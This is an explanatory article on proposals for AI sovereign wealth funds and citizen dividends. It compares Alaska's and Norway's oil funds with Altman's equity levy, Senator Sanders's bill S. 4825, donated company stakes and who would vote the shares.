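# AI sovereign wealth funds and citizen dividends

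## The oil funds of Alaska and Norway and the case for an AI version

An AI wealth fund is a public fund that would own shares in AI companies and pay citizens a regular sum from the shares' earnings. Several American proposals would create one, and most cite the oil funds of Alaska and Norway as models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sketched an American Equity Fund in 2021, and OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced S. 4825, a bill that would transfer half the equity of large AI companies to a public fund.

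A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of investments that a government holds for a public purpose. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, adds that specific laws normally fix how such a fund gets its cash, and when and why a government may take cash out. An equity stake is ownership of part of a company through its shares, with or without votes. A citizen dividend is a regular, equal cash payment to every eligible resident or citizen from publicly owned assets. (A company's dividend is something else, the cash it pays to its own shareholders, and a fund can own a great many shares without receiving much of it.)

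Universal basic capital means giving everyone a share of income-producing assets. Universal basic income gives everyone cash from any source, so a government could fund it from ordinary taxes without owning any assets.

### Alaska's Permanent Fund

Before Alaska created its fund, it had received $900 million from the Prudhoe Bay oil field. In April 1975 Terry Gardiner, a member of the state House, wrote to Alaska's newspapers asking what had happened to the money. According to Commonwealth North (2026), an Alaskan public-affairs forum, his question became a key factor in building support for saving part of any future windfall.

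Voters approved the fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. They had to amend it because it barred the state from reserving tax or licence revenue for a special purpose. An Alaska Supreme Court opinion recounts how the voters added an exception to that ban. The new section, *Alaska Permanent Fund*, requires the state to save at least 25 percent of its mineral lease rentals, royalties, bonuses and similar receipts. A royalty is the share of production, or of its value, that a company owes to the mineral's owner. The state may use the saved principal only for income-producing investments. The income goes to the general fund, the state's main spending account, unless a law directs it elsewhere.

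The 25 percent is a minimum. The current statute, also on FindLaw, keeps that rate for leases that the state issued up to December 1, 1979, and raises it to 50 percent for royalties from later ones. Cole recalls in *The Permanent Fund at 50* that the House voted in 1976 to save all mineral production taxes as well, which might have made the fund grow faster, but the Senate refused. The fund therefore draws on what Alaska collects as a landowner and on some mineral revenue that the federal government shares with the state, but not on production taxes.

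Oil royalties now add far less to the Alaska Permanent Fund each year than the fund's own income does. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages the fund, valued it at $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026 (APFC, 2026). In the year to that date, royalties added $535 million, while the fund's net income was $10.1 billion. The state drew $3.8 billion, about seven times the royalties, and the fund is now the largest source of the state's unrestricted revenue. The draw pays for government services and the yearly dividend that residents have received since 1982.

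Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal from being spent, but does not by itself protect it from inflation. The legislature has to appropriate money to preserve the principal's purchasing power, and in fiscal year 2026 it appropriated none. APFC estimates that the transfer would have been $1.5 billion.

APFC's trustees set a target allocation, starting in July 2026, of 34 percent publicly traded shares, 20 percent bonds and other fixed income, 17 percent private equity (stakes in companies that do not trade on an exchange) and 10 percent real estate. Smaller holdings make up the rest.

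### Norway's oil fund

Prospectors found one of the world's largest offshore oil fields in Norwegian waters in 1969. Parliament passed the law behind the fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996, according to *The fund in brief* by Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). NBIM is the arm of the central bank that runs the fund, officially called the Government Pension Fund Global.

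Norway saves far more of its oil money than Alaska does. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework* explains that the state must put its entire net cash flow from petroleum into the fund, and that only Parliament can decide to take money out. That cash flow is large partly because the state entered the oil business. The City of Oslo's *The Norwegian Oil Fund* describes how Norway founded a state oil company in 1972, on the principle that the state should own half of every oil licence. The state still owns 67 percent of the company, now called Equinor.

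Norway's fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on September 30, 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) puts that at about $2.3 trillion, roughly 25 times the size of Alaska's fund. Less than half of the total came from deposits of oil and gas money, and most of the rest came from investment returns.

All of the fund's investments are outside Norway because, according to NBIM's *Invested globally outside Norway*, investing the money in the small home economy would overheat it. In mid-2026, the fund was 72.1 percent shares and 25.8 percent fixed income, with small amounts of real estate and renewable energy, according to NBIM's *The investments*. It owns almost 1.5 percent of all shares in the world's listed companies.

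Under a 2001 rule, Norway's government may spend, over time, only the fund's expected return after inflation. The finance ministry first estimated that return at 4 percent a year and cut the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. The percentage is a guide to average spending, so the government can spend more in a slump and less in a boom. When the fund's value changes sharply, the ministry spreads the adjustment over several years.

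Norway smooths its spending from the oil fund because a budget that followed the market quarter by quarter would be unmanageable. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reported that the government proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner of fund money in 2027, or 2.7 percent of the fund. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner, more than the government planned to spend in all of 2027.

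Norway's fund does not pay citizens directly. Withdrawals go into the state budget and, according to NBIM, make up almost 20 percent of it. Norway is therefore a precedent for a large, disciplined public fund, but Alaska is the proposals' only precedent for a citizen dividend.

### Two arguments for an AI fund

Gardels argues in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that AI is separating the creation of wealth from jobs. As machines do more of the work, labour earns less of the value, and the income goes to whoever will "own the robots". The richest tenth of Americans now hold 93 percent of the country's equities, so Gardels concludes that more people need to be owners.

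The premise of such a shift is a contested forecast. Gardels offers no data on labour's share of income to show that it is happening, and the 93 percent figure describes only who would gain from it. The roughly 200 economists and computer scientists who signed a public letter in July 2026, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned only that AI "could bring" large-scale job displacement, along with major gains in living standards.

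Job losses from AI don't have to be certain to justify a fund, because public ownership would be something like insurance. Shares in the companies that profit from automation should be worth most if wages do badly. If AI displaces few workers, the fund may disappoint, but people will still have their pay.

The fund can insure people against lost wages only if it owns the companies that profit from AI. If AI developers compete fiercely, most of the gains could go to the businesses that use their models, and a fund invested mainly in developers would miss them. The fund in OpenAI's proposal could hold both AI companies and the wider set of firms that adopt the technology. The wage argument therefore supports a broad portfolio much like Norway's, whose returns depend fairly little on which company wins.

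A government could tax company profits and hand out the proceeds, but owning shares lets it benefit from growth sooner. A company that reinvests everything may report little profit for years while its share price climbs, so shareholders gain long before tax receipts rise. Gardels argues for ownership because owners share in compounding growth, but that reason is incomplete, since tax receipts grow with profits too.

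Senator Sanders makes a different case, based on what the public is owed. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an opinion article in The New York Times, he argues that AI developers built their models from humanity's books, songs, journalism, computer code and research, mostly without asking or paying. Altman has said something similar, describing models as trained on our "collective experience, knowledge" and the "learnings of humanity". Sanders concludes that AI draws on "a public resource far more valuable than oil", and that the public should share in the wealth it produces, as Alaskans and Norwegians share in their oil wealth.

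### How far the oil comparison holds

The argument relies heavily on the comparison with oil to justify going from a grievance about training data to a claim on half of a company.

Alaska and Norway owned their oil before anyone pumped it. A company that wanted to drill on Alaska's land needed a lease, and the rents, bonuses and royalties in the 1976 amendment are the price of that lease. Norway went further and took half of each licence, which is a closer precedent for Sanders's 50 percent than the oil fund is. But the oil companies accepted those terms before they started drilling, whereas investors in OpenAI and Anthropic bought their shares under no such condition.

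Private companies pay to drill for oil too, so private investment in AI doesn't by itself undermine the analogy. The analogy is weaker because AI companies need to reinvest their money. The state receives an oil royalty as cash, or as oil that it can sell, but a share in a technology company brings in cash only when the company pays a dividend or the owner sells. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) points out that technology companies pay out very little and reinvest their profits in growth, and puts the 5 percent annual dividend that Sanders promises at about ten times the typical cash yield of technology shares. Schena likewise calls AI companies "high-growth and cash-hungry". If the government forced them to pay out more, they would have less for research, and the growth that the fund was meant to capture would slow.

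Cameron then argues that a fund can't both use its votes and spend its wealth, because spending means selling. This seems overstated. Norway's spending rule bases withdrawals on the fund's total expected return, including rising share prices, rather than on the dividends it receives. A fund that received no dividends and sold 3 percent of its remaining shares each year would still have about 74 percent of them after ten years. At 5 percent a year, it would have about 60 percent. It would lose votes, but slowly. The more serious concern is having to sell in a year when AI shares have crashed. Norway's fund can withstand such a crash because its investments are spread across nearly everything.

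Alaska and Norway took income from one risky industry and invested it across many others, whereas S. 4825 would start with large stakes in a few American companies in one industry. The nearest Norwegian equivalent to those stakes is the state's 67 percent share of Equinor, which is not part of the oil fund.

Oil also runs out, and both funds exist to turn a resource that people can sell only once into lasting savings. Training an AI model on a novel doesn't use up the novel or the knowledge in it. There may be good reasons to save AI wealth for later generations, but replacing a used-up resource isn't one of them.

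On ownership, Sanders replies that the public's knowledge came first and that the companies took it "without permission, without acknowledgment, without compensation". On this view, the lack of a lease is the wrong that the bill would correct, so it can hardly count as an objection to the bill. This is a fair point and supports some kind of payment, but an equal dividend for Americans is harder to justify. Much of the material that Sanders lists has identifiable authors, and if developers wronged them, the natural remedy is to pay those authors. The older stock of ideas and facts is common property in a looser sense, because everyone may use it, including AI companies, and no government ever held it the way Alaska held Prudhoe Bay. Sanders also writes that wealth from humanity's knowledge must benefit humanity, yet the payments would go only to the American people. Norway didn't have this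 difficulty because its oil lay in Norwegian waters. The argument also gives no reason to set the public's share at half rather than a twentieth or nine-tenths, whereas an oil lease settles the price.

Some writers compare AI with electricity rather than oil. In *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, Gioino (2026) writes that only about a tenth of rural Americans had power in the 1930s, largely because private utilities refused to serve unprofitable areas, until the federal government stepped in. Gioino is sympathetic to public ownership, but the problem in this example is access, which a government can fix through public utilities or regulation without paying dividends.

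The wage argument doesn't depend on the oil analogy, because it doesn't assume that the public already owned anything. It rests on a forecast about income and on who owns shares today. But it doesn't explain why AI companies in particular should give up shares for nothing. A government that relies on it still has to get the shares from somewhere, and unlike Alaska it has no royalties to save. If the oil analogy fails, the collective-knowledge argument supports only a claim for compensation, which licence fees might satisfy just as well as stock.

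## Taxes that companies would pay in shares

A government with no royalties to save can still acquire shares by taxing companies and accepting stock as payment. Altman's American Equity Fund would collect a small stake in every large company each year, while S. 4825 would take half of each large AI company all at once.

### Altman's yearly levy

*Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) described the American Equity Fund. Every company above a valuation the essay doesn't specify would pay 2.5 percent of its market value each year in shares. The tax would cover large companies of all kinds, because Altman expected much of the new wealth to go to firms that use AI. It therefore fits the wage argument for a fund better than a tax on AI developers alone would.

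Private landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value each year, in dollars. Altman chose land because its supply is fixed and because it gains value largely from what other people build around it, as the nineteenth-century economist Henry George argued. Every citizen over 18 would receive a yearly payment of dollars and shares to use as they liked, though nobody could sell or borrow against future payments.

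Altman started with about $50 trillion of American companies and $30 trillion of private land, and assumed that both would double within a decade, to $160 trillion in all. The tax would make these assets less attractive to own, so he allowed for a 15 percent fall in value, which leaves $136 trillion. A 2.5 percent tax on that raises $3.4 trillion. Each of 250 million adults would get $13,600, close to Altman's figure of about $13,500. About $8,500 of it would be in shares and $5,100 in cash.

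The estimate is generous because it counts the full value of American companies, although the smaller ones would be exempt. It also applies the full 2.5 percent rate, which Altman wanted to phase in and reach only after GDP had grown by 50 percent. The American economy took 13 years to grow that much before 2019, so adults would get the full payment within a decade only if growth sped up, as Altman expected.

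The $13,500 payments would also use up the entire year's tax receipts, so the American Equity Fund would build up no savings, unlike the funds of Alaska and Norway. Any saving would be up to the citizens who received the shares, which makes the plan a form of universal basic capital. GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022) is the transcript of a seminar where Altman discussed this with William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution. Gale thought that handing out shares instead of cash would make little difference at first, but that people would be more likely to save shares. Altman also expected attitudes to change, because someone who owns a share of Amazon is pleased when Amazon does well.

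### How dilution works

Companies would find it easiest to pay the levy by issuing new shares. This causes dilution, a fall in the percentage of the company that existing owners hold. If a company with 975 shares issues 25 more to the fund, the fund owns 2.5 percent of the 1,000 shares, and the stake of an investor with 195 shares falls from 20 percent to 19.5 percent. The existing owners bear the tax through their smaller stakes, and the company spends no cash.

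If the company does this every year, after n years the original owners keep 0.975^n of it, and the company has issued the rest, 1 − 0.975^n, to outside recipients. The last two columns below are for an original holding initially worth $100 in a company whose total value doubles every decade.

| Years | Original owners' share | Issued to recipients | Holding with the levy | Holding without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
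| 1 | 97.5% | 2.5% | $104 | $107 |
| 10 | 77.6% | 22.4% | $155 | $200 |
| 20 | 60.3% | 39.7% | $241 | $400 |
| 30 | 46.8% | 53.2% | $374 | $800 |

The original owners still get richer as long as the company grows faster than the levy dilutes them, so Altman wanted the rate to be much smaller than companies' average growth. In a company that never grew, a levy of 2.5 percent a year would reduce the value of their holdings by 22 percent in ten years. Avi-Yonah (2026) warns in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that taking more shares each year could "completely dilute" private shareholders. At 2.5 percent, they would lose their majority after 28 years but still hold 28 percent of the shares after 50 years, so "completely" is an exaggeration.

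The recipients' column shows the shares that citizens have received, including any they have since sold. People who need the money will sell, probably to people who already own plenty of stock, so ownership could end up much less widely spread than the percentages show.

### Half of each large AI company

Sanders introduced S. 4825 on June 18, 2026, and it went to committee the same day, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, applies to any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI business. Companies under common control count as one, so a firm can't stay under the threshold by splitting its sales among subsidiaries.

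AI business covers four kinds of activity:

- AI data centers, including any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware
- the chips, computers, networking equipment and storage that go into such centers, or that companies use to train or run AI models at scale
- developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust each year
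- researching or making advanced robots for commercial or industrial use

Bernie Sanders' proposed tax would cover more companies than OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) names Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among those affected. But a bank or retailer that replaced half its staff with AI would owe nothing, because the tax wouldn't apply to companies that only use AI.

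S. 4825 requires the Treasury to hold 50 percent of a company's shares immediately after the company pays the tax. A company with 1,000 shares would therefore have to issue 1,000 new ones, and an investor with 10 percent would be left with 5 percent. If it issued only half as many new shares as it already had, the public would own 500 of 1,500, or a third. The new shares must match the existing classes of stock in exact proportion, so the fund would also get votes, which a seven-member commission would cast.

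Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that Sanders calls this a "one-time" tax, but that describes only the first payment. Whenever the company later issued shares, it would have to issue an equal number to the fund. The rule covers shares issued to new investors and shares paid to employees, even under awards the company made before the tax applied.

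A company that crossed the $200 million threshold in a later year would also have to hand over half its equity. One that underpaid would owe enough extra shares to bring the public's holding to 60 percent. To help the tax authorities find AI sales, businesses would have to report large purchases from AI companies. The reporting threshold would be $25 million, according to the sponsor's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

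A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the tax would then fall only on the AI part. The separated AI company could not run or finance any other kind of business, share directors with a non-AI company or enter a joint venture with one. A company with another line of business could not own it either. Read literally, the bill would therefore stop an ordinary technology company from keeping a stake in an AI developer.

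Axios compares dividing AI from non-AI business with dividing online from offline business in 1998, just before that distinction disappeared. A search engine that answers questions with a language model, for example, is hard to classify as either AI or non-AI. A company would have only 90 days to divide its business, which is very little time, and the tax would be due at the deadline even if it hadn't finished.

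Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19 about a proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69 percent among the 849 people who read that "a Senator" had proposed it and 64 percent among the 841 who read that Sanders had, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Among Republicans, support was 59 percent without Sanders's name and 48 percent with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

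The 69 percent probably overstates firm support. Respondents had no "don't know" option, and 48 of the 69 points came from people who only "somewhat" supported the idea. The question didn't mention that companies would get nothing in return or that the government would gain shareholder votes. Earlier in June, the same pollster asked people to choose the AI policies they wanted from a list. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that a combined tax and dividend came first, but that only 39.9 percent chose it.

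Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Unless it passes, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

### Avoidance and valuation

Gale liked the spirit of Altman's plan but worried about how it would be administered. A tax on some kinds of wealth encourages people to move their money into others, such as bank deposits, gold, art and yachts, and a tax on all wealth requires officials to value things that rarely change hands. Altman replied that taxing companies is much easier than taxing people because companies have a share price. Altman didn't much mind if rich people bought yachts instead, because the value of a yacht doesn't compound.

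A private company has no daily share price, but it can calculate a tax of 2.5 percent or 50 percent of its shares without knowing what they are worth. S. 4825 uses valuations of unlisted companies only to calculate the fund's yearly payout, and it lets the Treasury use the latest transaction price or an appraisal. Altman's plan requires a valuation to decide which companies are large enough to pay, and also when a private company pays in cash, which Altman would allow for those that put off a stock market listing for many years. The tax on land is harder to calculate because it is in dollars. Altman suggested federal assessors, or local ones who would have to revalue a whole district if sale prices differed too much from their estimates.

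Companies could also try to avoid the tax by moving abroad. Altman would look at how much of a company's revenue comes from America, wherever it has its headquarters. An audience member at the seminar asked how anyone would calculate that for a company like Alphabet. Altman answered that companies already report revenue by region. Gale thought the international problems could be solved, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income.

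S. 4825 targets companies that move their legal home by merging with a foreign firm. It would generally still treat such a company as American if its old shareholders owned most of the merged firm, or if its managers stayed in the United States and the firm still did substantial business there. These rules would make it hard for OpenAI to leave, but they wouldn't cover a founder who starts a similar company in London or Toronto. The bill's definition of an AI company doesn't exclude foreign firms, but the U.S. government would have trouble making a company in another country issue shares to the Treasury.

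### The effect on investment

Altman acknowledged that a yearly tax on market value encourages companies to pay cash out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it. Once a company pays the cash out, it no longer owes the yearly tax on it. The incentive is modest at a tax rate of 2.5 percent.

S. 4825 creates a much larger one, mostly through its rule on later share issues. Suppose a company that has already paid the tax is worth $100 billion, with the fund and the private owners holding $50 billion each. If it sells $10 billion of new shares to outside investors, it must also give the fund an equal number for free. If the company just holds the cash, it is worth $110 billion. The fund then has $55 billion, the new investors have $10 billion, and the earlier private owners have $45 billion, which is $5 billion less than before the sale. These owners break even only if the company turns the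 $10 billion it raised into $20 billion of value.

The company could avoid this by borrowing or by reinvesting its profits, because the fund would then bear half the cost. But young AI companies often have no profits to reinvest, and lenders are wary of them. The rule would therefore fall hardest on the firms trying to catch up with the leaders.

The threshold has a similar effect on start-ups. A company with $201 million of AI sales would give up a 50% stake, while one with $199 million would owe nothing. Some companies would presumably stop selling for the year at $199 million. *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, makes this criticism and also argues more broadly that the risk of confiscation distorts investment. Under S. 4825, investors in a start-up would know from the beginning that they would lose half the company if it succeeded,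 so they would pay less for its shares. A one-time tax imposed without warning on existing companies might do little to change future decisions.

The proposal behind the bill comes from the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, they reply that any forecast about investment is speculative, that AI is probably lucrative enough to withstand the tax, and that the tax would partly offset the tax breaks AI already enjoys. Their argument may hold for a small stake, but it is much harder to believe at 50 percent, with matching shares at every later issue. A smaller percentage or a gradual scale above the threshold would answer much of the criticism.

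Axios also asks whether the tax would hurt the ordinary Americans it is meant to help, since pension funds and workplace retirement accounts own these companies too. It would cost them some money. But if the richest tenth of Americans hold 93 percent of the country's equities, everyone else would lose only about $7 of every $100 taken from American shareholders and would receive about $90 of every $100 paid out equally. The people outside the top tenth who lost more than they received would mostly be those with unusually large retirement savings.

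### The constitutional challenge

If S. 4825 became law, companies or their shareholders "may challenge its constitutionality", according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The report doesn't give the grounds for a challenge, but lawyers on both sides of the debate have.

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (Somin, 2026) argues that stock is private property and that seizing half of it is plain confiscation, just as seizing half of someone's house would be. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect this challenge. If the courts agreed with it, the government would have to pay fair market value for the shares, which would defeat the purpose of the tax. xAI has already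 invoked the clause against a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, as Lawfare reports.

Somin wrote before Sanders published the bill, which taxes the company in new shares and does not transfer anyone's existing shares. Governments collect taxes without compensating anybody. Taxes also don't have to be paid in cash. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

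A second problem is that the Constitution requires Congress to apportion any "direct" tax among the states by population. The oyster case doesn't resolve this problem, because the rule doesn't bind Maryland. Apportioning this tax would be absurd, because a state with few AI shareholders would owe as much per resident as California. An excise, which is a tax on an activity, only has to be uniform across the country. That is presumably why S. 4825 imposes an "excise tax on systemically important AI activity" rather than a tax on owning AI companies.

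It is unclear whether the tax would count as an excise. Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that the scope of the apportionment rule is far from certain. An excise normally rises with the activity, as a fuel tax does with gallons sold, but here a company with $201 million of AI sales and one with $20 billion would both owe half their equity. That looks more like a tax on property. On takings, issuing new shares is legally different from taking existing ones, but the economic effect is the same, because an investor whose stake falls from 10 percent to 5 loses as much as one who has to hand over half their shares. Altman's smaller levy would face the apportionment question too, though he suggested a constitutional amendment to set the permitted range of rates, which could also settle whether the tax was legal.

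### Does the corporate income tax already do this?

The federal government taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. Avi-Yonah describes an argument by the economist Dean Baker that this already makes the government a kind of partner, because it also shares in losses, which companies can use to reduce later tax bills. On this view, the public already has something close to a non-voting stake in every profitable AI company. Baker proposed replacing the tax with a 21 percent government shareholding.

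A tax paid in shares differs most from a tax on profits when reported profits are a poor guide to a company's worth, as in the early, loss-making years of Amazon and Uber that Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite. Altman adds that companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore. The best argument for collecting shares is that a share in the parent company is a claim on its profits wherever its accountants record them.

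The profits tax would discourage investment less than S. 4825. If a company can deduct the full cost of a project immediately, a 50 percent profits tax takes half the return but also covers half the cost, so a project worth doing without the tax is still worth doing. Under S. 4825, the fund would get half the return on newly raised money without contributing any of that money. The profits tax has less of an advantage for start-ups, because a company without profits would have to wait to use its deductions.

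S. 4825 would leave the corporate income tax in place. From $100 of profit, the government would collect $21 in tax, and the fund would own half of the remaining $79, for a total public claim of $60.50. Congress could claim the same share of profits by raising the tax rate on AI companies to 60.5 percent. That rate would be startling, but the tax would avoid the apportionment problem because the Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from apportionment.

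## Donated stakes, voting rights and the government's conflict of interest

If AI companies donated shares to the public, Congress could avoid the legal fight over a tax paid in stock. OpenAI has proposed a fund that could start this way, and President Trump discussed stakes with AI companies in the summer of 2026. But a company that donates shares may want something in return from the government that regulates it.

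### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in an April 2026 policy paper. In the passage Gardels quotes, the fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no investments today. It could pay its returns directly to citizens.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to "best seed the Fund", so OpenAI didn't promise any shares of its own. The passage on the fund also sets no size for it and no rule for voting its shares. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

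Anthropic has committed itself to less than Senator Sanders suggests. Sanders wrote that the company had "similarly proposed" national funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists national sovereign wealth funds as an option if AI causes dramatic job losses. It collects nine kinds of policy, many from outside economists, and says the ideas don't necessarily represent the company's positions. S. 4825 credits Anthropic with wanting to distribute AI wealth "more equitably", but Anthropic was quoting someone else.

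Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* comes closer to taking a position. At about 5 percent unemployment, it would let existing investment accounts hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 percent, its priority is more unemployment insurance. It mentions sovereign wealth funds only for "unprecedented" unemployment, as something a response "might include".

### The White House talks

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that Americans should be partners "in this revolution", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). He added that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics, although Trump was discussing voluntary stakes and Sanders a compulsory tax. According to Schena, Vice President JD Vance also indicated that month that the White House would support owning AI stock.

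Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children that opened for contributions on July 4.

Bessent's idea faces a legal limit, because the accounts may hold only funds that track the overall American stock market, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). Unless Congress changed that rule, someone would have to sell the AI shares and put the cash into index funds. Government bodies may already contribute for a whole class of children, including every child in the country, and these contributions don't count toward each child's $5,000 yearly limit.

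Children would then own a slice of the whole market, but the difference may be smaller than it sounds. Eight large technology companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500's value, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bigger drawback is that adults would get nothing. Bessent's plan would provide universal basic capital for one generation, with no regular payment.

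Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, has promised to give $320 million of her own stock to Trump Accounts, one share for each of about two million children, according to *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts* (Hoffman, 2026). Her gift costs SpaceX's other shareholders nothing, whereas a company that issued new shares to the government would dilute all its existing shareholders.

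On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Altman was also suggesting that every leading AI company give 5 percent, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). At a valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth $42.6 billion, more than the $27 billion total that Schena gives for the administration's 30 deals with companies since January 2025. As of July, the White House had released no details of any AI stake, according to the Congressional Research Service.

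### Whether Congress must approve

In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, which Bessent hoped to open within 12 months, though it would probably need congressional approval (Fortune, 2025). No formal fund existed by June 2026. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute quoted by Leddy, argues that an executive order can't create one.

According to *AI*, by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, OpenAI's gift would require Congress to set up the fund and name an agency to receive and hold the shares. Congress would also have to make rules for investing, selling and using the proceeds.

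Federal agencies have already acquired stakes in companies without a sovereign wealth fund, by using laws such as the Defense Production Act and by converting loans into shares. An agency might therefore be able to accept OpenAI's shares without a new law. But it could not pay citizens a dividend from them unless Congress appropriated the money, as the Constitution requires for any payment from the Treasury. Income from the current stakes goes to the government, and no law sets aside any of it for people who lose work to AI.

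### What the government gives in return

The nearest precedent is the government's 2025 stake in the chipmaker Intel. Intel had earlier received a $2.2 billion grant under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. The grant let the government take money back and share in profits, but Fortune (2026) reported in July that the government gave up both rights in the new deal. The Commerce Department received only about two-thirds of the shares when the deal closed. A third party holds the rest in escrow until Intel meets milestones in a Pentagon chip programme.

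Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's stake had pushed the price up sharply. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says a trust managed by Trump's children holds the assets. Even so, letting accounts in a president's name buy shares in a company the government partly owns is a poor model for a fund that is supposed to belong to everyone.

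Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want donated stakes to serve as insurance. Giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI may be a "bargain price" for Altman if it protects the company from regulation or leads the government to ban Chinese models. The other owners would still hold 95 percent, so they would gain if the government's goodwill raised the company's value by more than 5.3 percent.

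A less sinister explanation is that the owners fear something like S. 4825. If they thought the chance of losing half the company was more than one in ten, giving up 5 percent to remove that risk would be a good trade. Zuckerman is inferring a motive, and without published terms nobody can tell which explanation is right. Under either one, though, the owners would give the shares because they expected the government to treat them better.

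Donated shares don't put any public money into a company, so a stake would be a bailout only if the government paid for the shares or rescued the company later. Fortune (2026) argued in June that a stake in companies losing so much money would be a bailout. OpenAI's internal documents project a loss of $14 billion in 2026, and xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

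The Asset reasonably warns that public stakes could make AI companies "too big to fail", since letting one collapse would wipe out part of the public's savings. S. 4825 forbids using the fund's money to save a failing company, but it doesn't stop Congress from using other money.

Liam Byrne, a British member of Parliament, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). The fund would expand Britain's existing Sovereign AI Fund and take a share of the gains in explicit exchange for public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets that help a private company create value.

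Byrne's first example is electricity. Another 315 British data-centre projects have applied for grid connections, though some applications are probably speculative. Companies as large as Microsoft have received connection dates as late as 2033, and a company might gladly give up shares to connect several years sooner.

This is much closer to an oil lease than either OpenAI's gift or Sanders's tax. The government controls something the company needs, and the company can refuse the price before it builds. Its weakness is that the officials who decide which data centre gets power would also gain if the companies they chose succeeded.

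### Who would vote the shares

A public fund could hold shares without votes. It would collect dividends and gain from a rising share price, but it could not choose directors or block a merger. This is the simplest arrangement for a donated stake, and probably the easiest for a company to accept.

The fund could also keep its voting rights and have an arm's-length manager exercise them, as Norway does by placing its fund inside the central bank. Politicians would write the manager's instructions in advance and stay out of individual votes. A manager instructed to earn the best return will mostly vote as other investors do.

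S. 4825 would create a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI within the Treasury. The President would appoint the members with the Senate's consent, from lists that congressional leaders submit. The U.S. Senate text divides the seats as follows:

| List submitted by | Seats |
|---|---|
| Senate majority leader | Chair; labour representative; AI expert; public safety or national security representative |
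| Speaker of the House | Vice-chair; experienced manager of a public or similar fund; privacy expert |

No more than four members could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not own shares in an AI company, or work for one for five years after leaving.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes the lists as bipartisan. That description is generous, because the majority leader and the Speaker, who each lead the majority in their own chamber, would have to consult the other party's senior committee member on five seats but nobody on the chair and vice-chair. The terms are also not staggered, so one president could fill all seven seats at once.

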